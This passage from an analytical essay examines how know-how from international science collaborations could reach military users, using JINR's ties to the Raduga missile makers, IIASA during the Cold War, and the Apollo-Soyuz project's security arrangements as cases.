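Output of the Kh-101 has risen eight- to tenfold since 2022, to an estimated 420 to 600 missiles a year. Hryn'ova claims that JINR's long cooperation with the weapons makers "made possible" this increase and recent improvements in missile and bomb design. She infers this and does not trace any graduate, technique or device from JINR to the Kh-101. Raduga and its factory had been making cruise missiles for some forty years before the university existed, and she notes that the missiles depend on Western components and machine tools as well as skilled staff. JINR's teaching probably gave the arms makers more engineers to choose from, but it is unknown how much slower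 production would have grown without them.

Hryn'ova's own work also shows that the research plans are weaker evidence than they seem. JINR advertises links with 990 institutions, and she found that many of them do not know they are on the list. The plans include Los Alamos and Livermore, the two American nuclear weapons design laboratories, apparently because they take part in the same CERN experiments as JINR. On one slide, she calls a listed project with her own laboratory in Annecy a "fake collaboration". If JINR exaggerates its foreign partnerships, it may exaggerate its local ones too, so an entry naming Raduga does not establish how much Raduga did. The training course and the 2014 tests are better supported, because JINR also reported them in its news.

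JINR has not answered the charges. When Physics World covered the paper in April 2026, in *Joint Institute for Nuclear Research ‘deeply embedded’ in Russia’s military efforts*, a JINR spokesman said only that nobody from the administration could comment. The institute had also not commented for Swissinfo's *CERN has not completely cut ties with Russia* two years earlier. Basic facts therefore remain unsettled, such as what Raduga used the computing network for.

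President Vladimir Putin was more forthcoming when he visited Dubna on 13 June 2024, a week before a CERN vote on JINR. "We don't close anything, we don't hide anything," he told scientists there (quoted in T-invariant's *Window to the West*, 2024). According to Swissinfo, he also said that the joint efforts of science and industry were crucial to the country's security. Hryn'ova sent a letter to a CERN mailing list quoting what Putin and other officials had said in Dubna, as evidence that JINR served the Russian military. She was therefore already campaigning against the institute before she wrote the paper. Her documents are public and can be checked, but her conclusions need more caution.

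### How know-how gets out without breaking the rules

The peaceful-use rule in JINR's charter covers only "the research results obtained at the Institute". It does not mention teaching, shared computers, test stands or the later jobs of people trained by JINR staff.

Suppose a JINR physicist designs fast electronics for a particle detector and publishes the design. He also teaches an ordinary course at the university, where his students learn to find faults in such circuits and protect them from vibration. One of them takes a job at Raduga and uses the same skills on missile electronics. This is diversion, because a missile bureau has gained know-how from an international laboratory, even though JINR has kept to its charter and the student has taken no documents.

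The Soviet barriers at Dubna kept foreign visitors away from weapons work but did not stop the institute's know-how from reaching weapons makers. Chinese physicists had to go home before they could use their experience to help build a bomb, whereas a graduate in Dubna can work for a weapons maker across the river, such as Raduga. Russia, as the host state, gains most from this kind of diversion because these firms are Russian. Other members help fund the institute and send it scientists, but have no say over whom Raduga hires.

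Foreign scientists had a chance to notice the links. JINR's charter requires more than a third of its Scientific Council's members to come from outside the member states, so physicists from non-member countries sat on the body that approved plans naming a missile factory as a participant. They may have missed the factory's name because the plans are long. The 2026 plan covers 73 projects and lists 898 collaborating institutions.

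### Who left and who imposed sanctions

JINR had 19 member states in the summer of 2022, according to Výzkumné infrastruktury's *Czech Republic withdraws from the Joint Institute for Nuclear Research* (2022). The Czech president signed his country's withdrawal that August. Poland and Ukraine also left, and Moldova followed later, leaving 15. Slovakia has suspended its participation. Bulgaria and Romania are still listed as members, but Berger-Hryn'ova describes their status as unclear since 2022. North Korea is also listed, although United Nations sanctions led to its suspension in 2015.

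The institute has looked for partners elsewhere. Egypt joined in 2021, and China has returned as a "partner country", a status that India and Brazil also hold. JINR was a platinum sponsor of the main international conference on particle physics, held in Brazil in July 2026, and had a representative on the conference's organising committee. JINR (2026) announced that it had opened an information centre in Hanoi in September. JINR's governing committee set up a working group in March 2026 to propose changes to the charter.

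Ukraine imposed sanctions on JINR on 8 August 2025. Ukraine's allies had not done so by June 2026, according to UNITED24 Media's *Russian Missile-Tied Institute Faces Scrutiny After Sponsoring Physics Conference in Brazil* (2026). Those calling for allied sanctions include Peter Beyer, a member of the German parliament quoted in Euromaidan Press' *Russian nuclear scientists may still spy on CERN through FSB-linked institute*.

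Western measures have instead targeted companies around the institute. Raduga, the missile factory and Kronstadt are under sanctions. In 2025 the European Union banned its businesses from signing new contracts with any company in Dubna's special economic zone, but the ban does not stop JINR scientists from working on projects inside the Union. The United States has restricted cooperation with Russian institutions since 2014, and Hryn'ova believes this pushed JINR to do more of its research in Europe. In July 2026 the US Department of War published a list of 130 foreign institutions that it considers a risk to American-funded research. Babel's *Pentagon bans funding for research involving 130 organizations* reported that 33 of them are Russian, including Moscow State University, which has a department based at JINR.

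### Why CERN kept its agreement with JINR

CERN treated JINR and Russia alike at first. In March 2022 its governing council suspended JINR's observer status, stopped joint events and ruled out new collaborations. It also endorsed a halt to exchanges of money, materials and staff. But CERN had a separate agreement with each, and the one with Russia ended on 30 November 2024. Fewer than 500 scientists at Russian institutes then had to stop their work with CERN. A CERN spokesman estimated in Dawn that about 90 others had already moved to laboratories elsewhere and could continue.

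The JINR agreement was harder to end because it renewed automatically. CERN Council's *Decision-Making in Respect of Renewal of the International Cooperation Agreement* (2022) explains that it renews every five years unless one side gives notice at least six months beforehand. Opponents therefore needed a decision by the middle of 2024. They fell short of a two-thirds majority in March, when Germany abstained, and again on 20 June. According to Meduza's *Concerning CERN* (2024), 13 of the 23 member states voted in June to end the agreement, and 16 would have been enough. Swissinfo found that only Hungary clearly opposed ending it and that many countries abstained, which had the same effect under these rules as voting for JINR.

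CERN defended the exception on the grounds that JINR, like CERN, is an international organisation. Its spokesman told Swissinfo that CERN does only peaceful research and that relations with JINR were by then symbolic. The Hungarian delegate said the vote was simply about continuing a collaboration that worked well. Science4Peace, an association of scientists, argued more broadly against cutting ties, saying that sanctions isolate Russian physicists, hundreds of whom had signed a letter against the war, and do nothing to bring about a ceasefire. Borys Grynyov, Ukraine's delegate at CERN and for many years its government's representative at JINR, replied that Russia dominates the institute and that some of its research has military uses.

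Some Russian officials welcomed the wider break. Mikhail Kovalchuk, who heads the Kurchatov Institute, a large state research centre in Moscow, called the return of its specialists from CERN "a gift for us". A physicist at JINR told T-invariant that he knew dozens of people who had left for Germany and the United States, and none who had gone from Dubna to China. If the physicist is right, many of the people Kovalchuk expected back will not return.

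The exception also gave other Russian scientists a way back into CERN. T-invariant reported in 2024 that Russians and Belarusians who could no longer get passes for trips to Geneva through their own institutions were going to JINR to obtain new ones. In November 2025, 244 people from JINR, including family members, had access to CERN's site, and another 80 researchers could use its computers. With so many people involved, the relationship seems more than symbolic, but the CERN records that Hryn'ova cites do not show that any of them took technology to a weapons maker.

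European governments have made a similar exception for ITER. Russia was still taking part in the project in September 2026, according to Euronews' *Europe has cut ties with Russia* (2026). The CERN Council's published account of its June 2026 session includes no decision on JINR. The agreement now runs until January 2030, and the next deadline for stopping its automatic renewal is in mid-2029.

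## IIASA: an East–West institute with no secret research

The founders of the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA), unlike Dubna's, were already rivals, and they planned for mistrust from the start. They wanted researchers from both blocs to study problems that every industrial country had, such as pollution, energy supply and hospital management. The institute's method, systems analysis, treats something complicated as a set of connected parts. Researchers usually build a mathematical model of the system and use it to compare the likely results of different decisions.

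The idea for IIASA came from Lyndon Johnson's White House in 1966. *Scientific Cooperation as a Bridge Across the Cold War Divide* (McDonald, 1998) traces its history from there to the end of the Cold War. McDonald had been an assistant to the institute's first director, and he worked mainly from American papers and interviews with people who had run or supported IIASA, so his account is well informed but friendly. The first American negotiator was McGeorge Bundy, a former White House adviser who had become president of the Ford Foundation. His Soviet counterpart, Jermen Gvishiani, was deputy chairman of the State Committee for Science and Technology and the premier's son-in-law.

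The United States led the world in systems analysis, so both sides expected the methods to flow mostly eastwards. McDonald found that key people in both countries thought everyone would benefit if the Soviets learned from the Americans.

### How the founders designed it

The hardest problem was East Germany's status. Moscow wanted to raise it, but the United States did not recognise East Germany, and West Germany opposed its full participation in international institutions. This dispute kept the Soviet delegation away from a planning meeting in England in 1968. The negotiators avoided the dispute by making the institute non-governmental. Its members were academies of science and similar bodies, though most of the money they contributed came from their governments. Twelve of them founded the institute in London in October 1972. The arrangement also let Gvishiani work largely without interference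 from the Soviet Foreign Ministry.

The two sides settled most of their other disagreements by giving each something it wanted:

| Question | Soviet position | American position | Settlement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site | Vienna | London or Paris | Laxenburg, a palace about 15 km from Vienna |
| Power | A strong council | A free hand for the director | A Soviet council chairman, an American director, and an effective veto for each bloc |
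| Hiring | National quotas, and a say for each country over its own people | The director decides | The director decides, but each member can have at least one researcher chosen from its nominees |
| Research | Mainly methods | Mainly practical problems | Both |

The division of the two top posts began as a spoken agreement in Moscow in 1969. The negotiators also agreed that each superpower would pay a third of a $3 million budget. By 1985 IIASA had more members, and a briefing paper in the Reagan Library's White House folder *Science/Space, etc* gives each superpower's share as a quarter.

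Gvishiani proposed English as the only official language. The Canadian signatory recalled that at the first council meeting, a Soviet member began speaking in Russian and Gvishiani stopped him after one sentence. When the French member then tried French, Gvishiani told him that if the Russians could speak English, surely he could too.

The founders agreed very early to keep to peaceful subjects. Howard Raiffa, the Harvard professor who became the first director, preferred long-range problems because governments seemed less likely to interfere with them. He also set up a group to work on methods, where researchers could take refuge if governments interfered anyway. In 1974 he proposed a summer exercise on questions such as the economics of deep-sea mining, which law-of-the-sea negotiators were then discussing. The council turned it down as too political.

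A year later, a subsidiary of an American defence company suggested that IIASA model the strategic interaction between the superpowers. The reply, quoted in Rindzevičiūtė's *The Power of Systems* (2016), called this "precisely the kind of idea" that IIASA would "utterly refuse to work on". One of the institute's early successes was a study of the spruce budworm, a caterpillar that damages North American forests.

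The Eastern members and Japan at first wanted national organisations to approve papers before publication, which could have given governments another way to interfere. They settled for a printed disclaimer saying that a paper gave only its authors' views. No member could therefore hold back a result, and both blocs could read everything the institute published.

### Choosing the Soviet researchers

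On paper, IIASA's director had more power over staff than Dubna's did. The Soviet negotiators had resisted this. McDonald thinks Gvishiani conceded the last disputed point, the choice of research leaders, because he had come to trust Raiffa.

In practice Raiffa could not recruit whomever he liked from the Soviet Union. After about six months of argument, he and the Soviet member organisation compromised. The Soviets would submit a list of candidates, and if Raiffa wanted none of them, the Soviets could choose to extend it. He also gave every researcher a fixed-term contract, partly because he could not judge in advance which Eastern candidates would work out. The Soviets insisted on contracts of at least two years until several of their own appointments went disastrously wrong.

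Rindzevičiūtė, who interviewed former staff and used archives in Moscow and Laxenburg, describes how the lists of Soviet scientists were drawn up. Invitations went through the State Committee and the Academy of Sciences, where officials changed the names to suit competing institutes. On walks in the woods with Gvishiani, Raiffa learned to mention the people he wanted. Gvishiani never said yes or no, but some of the names later appeared on the official list. One scientist told Rindzevičiūtė that he had never thought of applying until the State Committee "summoned" him.

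McDonald writes that the restricted lists were gone by the end of Raiffa's term in 1975, and that directors increasingly asked for people by name. Yet Rindzevičiūtė found that in the early 1980s IIASA's leaders still complained that too many Soviet researchers were narrow specialists or spoke poor English. Both accounts can be right, because a director could refuse a candidate or ask for a better one but could not make Moscow send anyone.

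### Two defences against spying

According to McDonald, the founders intended two features of IIASA partly as protection against intelligence agencies. The director controlled hiring. Governments had more say over appointments at other international agencies in Vienna, so a spy could presumably have got a job there more easily. IIASA also did no confidential research, so there were no secrets to find.

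Raiffa kept no confidential files and never locked his office. He knew that some of his staff probably worked for intelligence services, and he tolerated them, which dismayed American officials. According to Rindzevičiūtė, he chose assistants with known KGB connections to show that he had nothing to hide. Several former staff members remembered Russian secretaries who were "very nice people, but also very obviously KGB".

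The first defence was therefore weak. The Soviet authorities drew up the lists, Raiffa could not vet the people on them, and he knowingly accepted some suspected agents. The second worked better, because an agent who searched Raiffa's desk would have found only papers that the institute was willing to show him. But it did nothing to stop an agent from using a job at IIASA to meet people elsewhere, or from questioning a Western colleague about work done at home.

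Computers were another weak point. In 1970 Soviet officials gave the American negotiators a confidential paper hinting that they might not join unless Washington exempted the institute from its embargo on computer exports to the Soviet Union. The Americans ignored the hint and the Soviets did not press it. Rindzevičiūtė reports that IIASA's council later chose to do without the latest computers, partly to discourage Soviet espionage.

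Although IIASA kept slow computers in its palace, its researchers could run calculations on fast ones in other countries. By 1973 they could use a supercomputer in Frankfurt from a terminal in Laxenburg, and in 1974 the institute set up an experimental link to the Institute of Control Sciences in Moscow.

### How the Soviet side watched its own people

McDonald thinks the suspected Soviet and East European agents were probably there more to watch their own nationals than to spy on the West. Rindzevičiūtė's interviews support this. A scientist from Akademgorodok, a research town in Siberia, recalled that someone often followed him when he visited colleagues' homes in Vienna in the 1980s. Another, who moved in 1985 from a rented flat to a compound for Soviet citizens, believed his new flat was bugged and turned up the radio when he had guests.

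The Soviet embassy also took much of the Soviet researchers' pay. The man from Akademgorodok gave it about half his salary every month, and another scientist gave about 70 per cent. IIASA paid its researchers directly, so they were not on secondment in the usual sense, but the embassy's share left the Soviets nearly as dependent on home as seconded staff. It also limited their social lives, and Western colleagues recalled that they almost never joined them at restaurants or on skiing trips.

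Not everyone felt the pressure equally, and a mathematician from an elite Moscow institute found IIASA much like home. For Soviet researchers like him, the main attractions were the library and the photocopier. One administrator said you could always find a visiting Soviet scholar there.

Eastern European governments worried at least as much about losing people as about losing secrets. Czechoslovakia was reluctant to send good researchers in case they defected. Several Easterners approached Raiffa about defecting, and he always discouraged them. He also took care that Soviet scientists did not overstay their contracts. McDonald believes defections would probably have closed the institute.

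### The Belozerov affair

In its final issue, in 1981, the British news magazine *Now!* accused Arkady Belozerov of involvement in espionage about North Sea oil exploration. Belozerov was IIASA's secretary, responsible for its external relations. He denied the charge, but after talking to Roger Levien, the American who had succeeded Raiffa as director, he resigned at once because, he said, even an allegation could harm the institute. He then returned to the Soviet Union.

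That is McDonald's account. Rindzevičiūtė is almost certainly describing the same case when she writes that a Soviet staff member was "caught" trying to get confidential data about North Sea gas in Norway and was immediately sent home. Her wording treats as proven what McDonald calls an allegation. Belozerov's quick departure does not settle whether the allegation was true, since an innocent man might also have left to protect the institute.

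If the charge was true, having no secrets of its own did not protect IIASA from being used as cover for collecting other people's. The information about the North Sea had nothing to do with IIASA's research, but the institute would have given Belozerov a respectable job in the West and a reason to meet outsiders.

### Washington withdraws

The American contribution was already at risk for other reasons. In 1981 the new Reagan administration proposed to halve the budget of the National Science Foundation (NSF) division that paid for IIASA. The division decided to drop the institute because, it said, other programmes mattered more, the Soviets gave too little in return, and the research was poor. Congress restored the money for 1982, but the administration cut it again from the next budget, this time also citing national security.

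Austrian chancellor Bruno Kreisky asked Ronald Reagan to reconsider. Reagan's reply of 20 March 1982 is in the Reagan Library's *International Institute for Applied System Analysis*. He began with money and scientific priorities, then complained that the Soviets and East Europeans had used IIASA to reach Western scientists, techniques and data banks "beyond what normally would be approved on a bilateral basis", and had provided nothing comparable. He called the recent espionage case troublesome in itself. He wrote that these problems particularly concerned him because of the Soviet-backed repression in Poland.

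Reagan objected mainly to exchanges that IIASA was meant to allow. Soviet researchers were supposed to meet Western scientists there and learn their techniques. Johnson's officials had welcomed this because they hoped contact would gradually soften the Soviet system. Reagan wanted to isolate and pressure the Soviet Union, so the same contact now seemed to give the Soviets knowledge for nothing. He also asked for reciprocity, the equal exchange that both superpowers had insisted on at Dubna, but IIASA's founders had expected one side to do most of the teaching.

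The exchange was less one-sided than he suggested. IIASA's largest early project studied the world's energy supply, but the Soviet government would not release its own figures. A researcher on the project told Rindzevičiūtė that colleagues from East Germany and Prague helped prepare estimates and took them to Moscow. If experts there called a number unrealistic, the team changed it and tried again. The Soviet experts never handed over the secret figures but did help outsiders get closer to them, which was somewhere between permitted flow and a leak. IIASA's defenders told Washington that data on Soviet energy resources were available almost nowhere else.

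American researchers also gained from Soviet mathematics. The economist Brian Arthur, who was at IIASA from 1977 to 1982, was trying to show how small, early chance events can let an inferior technology take over a market. None of the American colleagues he asked could help him with the probability theory. Two Ukrainian mathematicians who shared his office, Yuri Ermoliev and Yuri Kaniovski, developed it for him, and the resulting theory of path dependence became influential in economics. It is hard to say whether this matched what Soviet researchers learned at IIASA, because nobody had a common measure for the two.

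In an April 1982 report, the House science committee rejected the administration's arguments about priorities, reciprocity and quality. It deferred to the president on national security but observed that "it is not clear that all the evidence has been fully evaluated".

The National Academy of Sciences, IIASA's American member, had gone further. Its president, Frank Press, told the White House in March that the academy had reviewed classified documents and still believed it should stay in the institute. The academy was defending its own membership, but it had seen at least some of the secret evidence. George Keyworth, Reagan's science adviser, replied the same day Reagan wrote to Kreisky. He cited "Soviet abuse of the Institute" as well as martial law in Poland, and advised the academy to give notice of withdrawal. At least part of the purpose was to punish Moscow over Poland, and no change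 at IIASA could have affected that motive.

IIASA's non-governmental design allowed a private learned society to take over the American membership. The National Academy left at the end of 1982, and the American Academy of Arts and Sciences replaced it the next day. The American Academy raised 1.15 million dollars for 1983, or 57 per cent of the American dues, while the Soviet member paid 1.92 million. Britain's Royal Society also left, but its intended successor could not raise the money.

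The Soviet Union came close to leaving too. Senior officials had decided to withdraw because they saw little reason to pay if the American government would not. Gvishiani got party secretaries to lobby his new superior, Guri Marchuk, who then won over Yuri Andropov, the head of the KGB and soon to be Soviet leader.

### The 1986 intelligence review

In 1984 the secretary of state, George Shultz, allowed government agencies to pay for individual IIASA projects if his department approved each one. Keyworth also softened his position, writing to IIASA's director in March 1985 that he thought the institute was a good concept. Congress then set aside $500,000 for IIASA in the NSF's 1986 budget. The NSF planned to spend most of it on sending American scientists to work there on environmental monitoring, sustainable development, population ageing and two mathematical subjects.

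The State Department asked for an assessment from COMEX, the committee that screened scientific visitors. The department summarised the result in a letter to the NSF, a copy of which is in the Reagan Library. COMEX had three worries:

- Soviet staff could exploit their access to information about advanced American technology.
- Some of the proposed modelling might have military uses.
- Soviet staff might get access to supercomputers and use them to obtain technical and manufacturing know-how that the United States had tried to deny them.

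One of the mathematical projects illustrates the worry about modelling. It dealt with stochastic optimisation, a set of methods for finding the best plan when some of the facts are uncertain. An engineer can use these methods to decide how much water to release from a reservoir without knowing how much rain will fall. An army can use similar mathematics to decide where to keep spare parts without knowing which vehicles will break down. Because the methods are dual-use, a researcher who learned them at IIASA could divert them simply by going home and applying them to a military problem.

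COMEX also found that the Soviets could not be denied such access at IIASA, given the way the institute worked. Every member's researchers worked in the same teams, and there were no closed rooms or restricted projects in which to keep the Americans' work separate. The same openness protected IIASA from the theft of secrets.

COMEX thought the United States might gain something in theoretical mathematics, where the Soviets were strong. Arthur's work with Ermoliev and Kaniovski suggests this was realistic.

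The State Department was willing to approve the grant if the NSF reviewed IIASA's procedures to prevent the abuses that COMEX had described. It is difficult to see how the NSF could have prevented them, since it would have been one funder among many and COMEX had just concluded that the access was inherent in the institute.

### What the vetting cost

IIASA's supporters submitted the proposal to the NSF in October 1985. In March 1986, after the defence secretary, Caspar Weinberger, raised security concerns, the National Security Council asked to review it as well. It refused the grant in March 1987, although Congress had already approved the money.

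Later proposals did better, and the NSF provided $455,000 for 1987 and $845,000 for 1989. But McDonald reports that each proposal took fourteen to fifteen months because officials added a security review to the NSF's usual scientific review. The money was unpredictable and tied to particular projects, while other members paid general dues, though some would have liked the same terms as the American member. By 1987 the American member was paying about half of what it owed, and most of the East European members had cut their hard-currency payments in proportion.

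This vetting probably added little security. The reviewers were vetting American funding, and Soviet researchers stayed at IIASA whatever the reviewers decided. Refusing a grant could mean that the Soviets met fewer Americans there, but it also meant that fewer Americans could learn from the Soviets or notice what they were doing.

### Was any harmful transfer shown?

No public document shows that a particular piece of knowledge passed through IIASA and helped the Soviet military. Reagan wrote of access in general terms and named no technology. In the State Department's summary, COMEX's worries about modelling and supercomputers are about what the Soviets might do. Belozerov denied the accusation against him, which was about oil exploration.

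Some of the secret record remains closed. The archive's list of withheld papers includes a two-page memo about the grant, dated 11 March 1986, which may be the COMEX assessment. Officials refused to release it in 2011. People still disagreed about the classified evidence in the 1990s. Some told McDonald that it fully justified the American withdrawal, and others that it was an embarrassment to the intelligence services.

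The Soviet Union did gain experience in systems analysis. In 1976 Gvishiani opened a sister institute in Moscow, the All-Union Scientific Institute of Systems Research, which had Western computers and 685 employees by 1980. He modelled it partly on RAND, the American think tank that helped develop systems analysis for military planning. The Moscow institute would be an obvious place to look for evidence that anyone used methods learned at IIASA for military purposes, but Rindzevičiūtė notes that its archives are closed to researchers.

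Even so, IIASA's contribution to Soviet military planning was probably small. Soviet publishers had been translating American books on the subject since the 1950s, including *The Economics of Defense in the Nuclear Age* in 1964. Working beside Western experts could have added tacit knowledge about how to use the methods, but the basic ideas were already in Soviet libraries. Andropov, as head of the KGB, seems to have needed persuading to stay in IIASA during the near-withdrawal of 1982, which is a small hint that Soviet intelligence did not value it highly. The role of the supercomputers is harder to judge because there is no public record of who used them for what.

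### The American return and IIASA today

American officials lost interest in the threat as the Cold War ended. One recalled that "fifty folks" from the Defense Department used to come to argue against IIASA whenever it was on an agenda. By early 1989 they had stopped coming. That November, after the American Academy had threatened to leave unless the government paid its full dues, an interagency meeting found no security reason left to stay out. In December, President George H. W. Bush decided that the government would take part again. His administration also wanted research on the economics of climate change, which IIASA was well placed to do.

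IIASA rearranged its international computer connections during the 1980s, and in 1989 two security experts from Bell Laboratories inspected its systems. It also introduced new procedures after Washington clarified which export controls applied to its equipment. McDonald learned that some of these steps had helped reassure Washington but could not find out which. The change in relations with Moscow probably mattered more.

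Another accusation about Russian staff came in May 2025, when the Austrian newspaper Der Standard alleged that a Russian fund under EU sanctions had paid an IIASA researcher to run a legal-aid contact point for Russians in Austria. TRT World's *Austria faces fresh Russian espionage claims after government promises law change* (2025) reports that he denied any involvement with the fund and that an internal IIASA inquiry found no evidence of wrongdoing. Unlike Belozerov, who had resigned, he kept his job.

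As in 1981, the allegation concerned activities outside the institute's research. Austria suited both blocs as a neutral host, but its prosecutors have difficulty bringing a case over spying that does not harm Austria itself. The government has promised to widen the law.

IIASA still lists the Russian Academy of Sciences, successor to the Soviet academy that helped found the institute, as a member. Brazil was a member from 2011 to 2024. In IIASA's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), the director general, Hans Joachim Schellnhuber, describes a year of "difficult adjustments" in which staff helped stabilise the institute's finances, and says the institute is turning back to science diplomacy. China has agreed to double its membership contribution from 2026.

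## Apollo-Soyuz: joining two spacecraft while guarding two space programmes

In May 1972, five months before the founding of IIASA, President Richard Nixon and the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, signed an agreement to join two spacecraft in orbit. On 15 July 1975, Alexei Leonov and Valery Kubasov took off from Kazakhstan in a Soyuz. Thomas Stafford, Vance Brand and Deke Slayton followed from Florida in an Apollo seven and a half hours later. The craft docked on 17 July, and the crews spent nearly two days visiting each other and doing joint experiments before returning to Earth separately.

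For three years before the flight, engineers met in Houston and Moscow for weeks at a time, then went home to build their own equipment. The Soviet side had more to hide. The Space Review's *Handshakes and histories* explains that the organisations that built Soviet spacecraft also developed intercontinental missiles, so Soviet officials had kept almost everything about them secret, including their failures, launch sites and the names of their leading engineers.

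### What the engineers had to tell each other

Cabin air was one of the first problems. Apollo crews breathed pure oxygen, while Soyuz crews breathed a mixture of oxygen and nitrogen much like ordinary air. NASA built a docking module, a small airlock between the two craft, where a visitor could adjust before entering the other cabin. The Soviets also agreed to lower the pressure in Soyuz during the joint flight, and on a rehearsal flight in December 1974 they reduced it to about two-thirds of normal atmospheric pressure. Because things burn more easily in air rich in oxygen, each side had to prove that the clothes and cameras its crew took across would not catch fire.

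To plan all this, the Americans needed to know how Soyuz supplied its crew with air. Ezell and Ezell (1978) describe how hard this was to find out in *The Partnership*, NASA's history of the project. In July 1972 the Americans received a Soviet diagram that showed bottles of oxygen and nitrogen, but the two Soviet engineers at the meeting could not say whether it showed the present system or a proposed one. The Americans learned only much later that Soyuz carried no bottled gas, and then understood why their Soviet colleagues had kept begging them to make Apollo more airtight. Apollo leaked about ten times as fast as Soyuz and made up the loss from extra oxygen, which Soyuz could not do.

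The crews also needed compatible radios. Before the talks, NASA's planners had considered whether to lend the Soviets American sets or give them specifications to build their own. Apollo's radio would soon go out of use, but the planners noted that it might contain ideas that were still current. NASA decided to supply finished sets for Soyuz and to build the radio that Apollo needed for the Soviet frequency. This meant Soviet engineers did not have to learn how to make the American sets, though they could still study them.

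Past failures were the most sensitive subject. Three cosmonauts had died on Soyuz 11 in 1971, and NASA wanted to know why before it sent Americans into a Soyuz. Konstantin Bushuyev, the Soviet technical director, gave a full explanation in October 1973. The explosive charges used to separate two parts of the spacecraft had all gone off at once instead of one after another. The jolt opened a valve at an altitude of 168 kilometres, the air escaped, and the crew died within about 30 seconds. American engineers checked the account against Soviet flight data and found that they matched.

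*The Partnership* describes this as a personal triumph for Bushuyev, who apparently had to persuade many people at home that the Americans needed the details. The Americans had already concluded that the fault could not endanger the crews while the craft were docked, so his explanation did more to build trust than to improve safety.

The Soviets were less open about spacecraft that were not part of the joint mission. Bushuyev described the flight of Salyut 2, a space station launched in April 1973, as normal, although American tracking stations reported that it had broken into many pieces. Boris Petrov, the senior Soviet representative, later said that nobody had ever planned to put a crew on it, but this did not explain the reported breakup.

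### Keeping to the interface

In autumn 1971, planners at NASA's centre in Houston proposed to share as little as possible beyond the interface, the place where the two sides' systems met. As *The Partnership* describes the plan, the two halves of the docking mechanism would follow the same specifications, while equipment such as radios only had to be compatible. For systems further from the interface, each side would often have to rely on the other's assurances and accept "less than-100% knowledge" of how they worked.

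From July 1972, five joint working groups, each with an American and a Soviet chairman, divided up the details: the flight plan and training, guidance and control, the docking mechanism, communications, and life support. They recorded their agreements in Interacting Equipment Documents, each of which covered something that affected both craft, such as the docking lights or the cabin air.

The document on the docking mechanism began as four sheets of drawings that Soviet and American engineers made together in Houston in the spring of 1972. Bill Creasy, one of the Americans, joked that the drawings broke the drafting conventions of both countries and probably several others. But engineers on both sides could build from them, and five later revisions added tolerances but changed little else.

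This system gave either side a reason to refuse questions about equipment that did not affect the other craft, but safety concerns kept adding to the list of equipment that did. For example, once the craft were docked, firing the thrusters on one would move both, so the Americans needed to know how Soyuz controlled its position. At a meeting in June 1973 the Soviet engineers were "unprepared to and reluctant" to give the agreed level of detail, according to *The Partnership*. One of them, V. P. Legostayev, made a special trip to Houston with the information the following month.

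The Americans tended to share more information than the Soviets expected. Bushuyev was surprised by the detail in a US safety report, which included control problems on two earlier American flights, Gemini VIII and Apollo 13. The Soviets sometimes left out important information. In July 1972 the two sides argued for hours about which craft should launch first. That night an American planner, Clarke Covington, had an interpreter read him a Soviet document and discovered that the Soviets would have a second Soyuz ready in case the first attempt failed. This removed the main American argument for launching Apollo first. Nobody in Houston ever learned why the Soviet engineers had not mentioned the second Soyuz.

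### A docking unit that could play either part

Both countries already had docking gear in which a probe on one craft went into a cone on the other, so two craft with probes could not dock. The gear also blocked the passage the crew needed to use. At the first talks, in October 1970, the Americans suggested fitting an Apollo-type cone to a Soviet craft. This would have made the Soviet craft the passive partner, and the Soviet engineers wanted an equal role. Jenks (2021), in *Androgynous Coupling and the Engineering of Peace*, adds that they did not want to redesign their craft around American gear because they might have to reveal sensitive information and get less in return.

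Caldwell Johnson, a NASA engineer, then described a unit that could be either active or passive. Vladimir Syromyatnikov, who had been designing something similar since 1968, presented much the same idea straight afterwards. The engineers called the new unit "androgynous".

Each craft carried a ring with three finger-like guides. The active craft extended its ring and moved toward the other. The guides aligned the two rings, and small latches connected them. The active craft then pulled its ring back, drawing the two craft together until stronger latches locked them and compressed the seals around an airtight tunnel. The two craft could swap roles for the next docking.

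Because the rings had to match but the machinery behind them did not, each country could build its own unit by its own methods, and neither had to explain the rest of its spacecraft. The design also spared both governments the embarrassment of having a passive spacecraft. Jenks reports Johnson's joke that no country wanted to play the female role in space in front of the whole world.

The engineers still had to agree on the details. The Americans had wanted four guides, but when the Soviets asked for three, Johnson agreed at once, which surprised them. Some of his colleagues in Houston accused him of giving in, although the Soviets adopted the American design for the latches.

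Apollo took the active role in the first docking and Soyuz in the second. During the second docking, Apollo's side thrusters fired by mistake and jolted both craft hard. The Soviet flight director, Alexei Yeliseyev, wrote that the Americans denied this until the flight data proved it, though Syromyatnikov later admitted that his own side was not entirely blameless. The agreed interface limited what each side had to reveal, but it could not protect either crew from a mistake on the other craft.

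### The ministry order of 29 December 1972

The Soviet space programme came under the Ministry of General Machine Building. On 29 December 1972 the ministry issued an order on how to work with the Americans without exposing its military projects. Roscosmos, the Russian space agency, has since declassified the order, and The Space Review quotes the main instructions:

1. Create a control centre where Americans and foreign reporters could be present during the flight. It would occupy a ballistics facility at TsNIIMash, a secret institute in Kaliningrad, a suburb of Moscow.
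2. Isolate the institute's defence work from the centre.
3. Prevent unofficial contact between the institute's specialists and the Americans, and limit where the Americans could go.
4. Have the main organisations involved, including the bureau that designed Soyuz, list the employees who could deal directly with Americans.
5. Take those employees off military work for as long as they were on the project.
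6. Coordinate all of this with the KGB, whose representatives would check that the organisations complied.

The centre was inside a secret institute because the institute already had a facility that could be converted. The ministry then had to wall off the rest of the institute. IIASA's founders had taken the opposite approach two months earlier and kept no secrets on site.

The fifth instruction addressed the risk that engineers would let secrets slip, which walls could not prevent. Engineers on the Apollo-Soyuz list no longer worked on missiles, so unlike the Dubna scientists, who moved between open and secret work, they could not reveal the latest missile developments. They still knew what they had learned before, and their old projects had to manage without them. The ministry apparently considered these drawbacks acceptable for a small group. The order is evidence of what the ministry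 intended, but it does not show how strictly the KGB enforced the rules.

### The professor from the Academy

The Soviets also concealed where their negotiators worked. NASA's official partner was the Soviet Academy of Sciences, which according to Jenks had nothing to do with developing Soviet space technology. The Americans could sign agreements with the Academy while the actual developers stayed hidden.

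The Americans knew Bushuyev as "the Professor", but he was one of the most senior designers in the bureau founded by Sergei Korolev, the leading figure in early Soviet rocketry. He had worked on missiles and spacecraft since 1946. The Space Review points out that even NASA's history, published three years after the flight, gives him no other affiliation. Georgy Tyulin, the deputy minister responsible for the Soviet half of the project, never met the Americans. Soviet officials did not publicly connect him with the space programme until the late 1980s.

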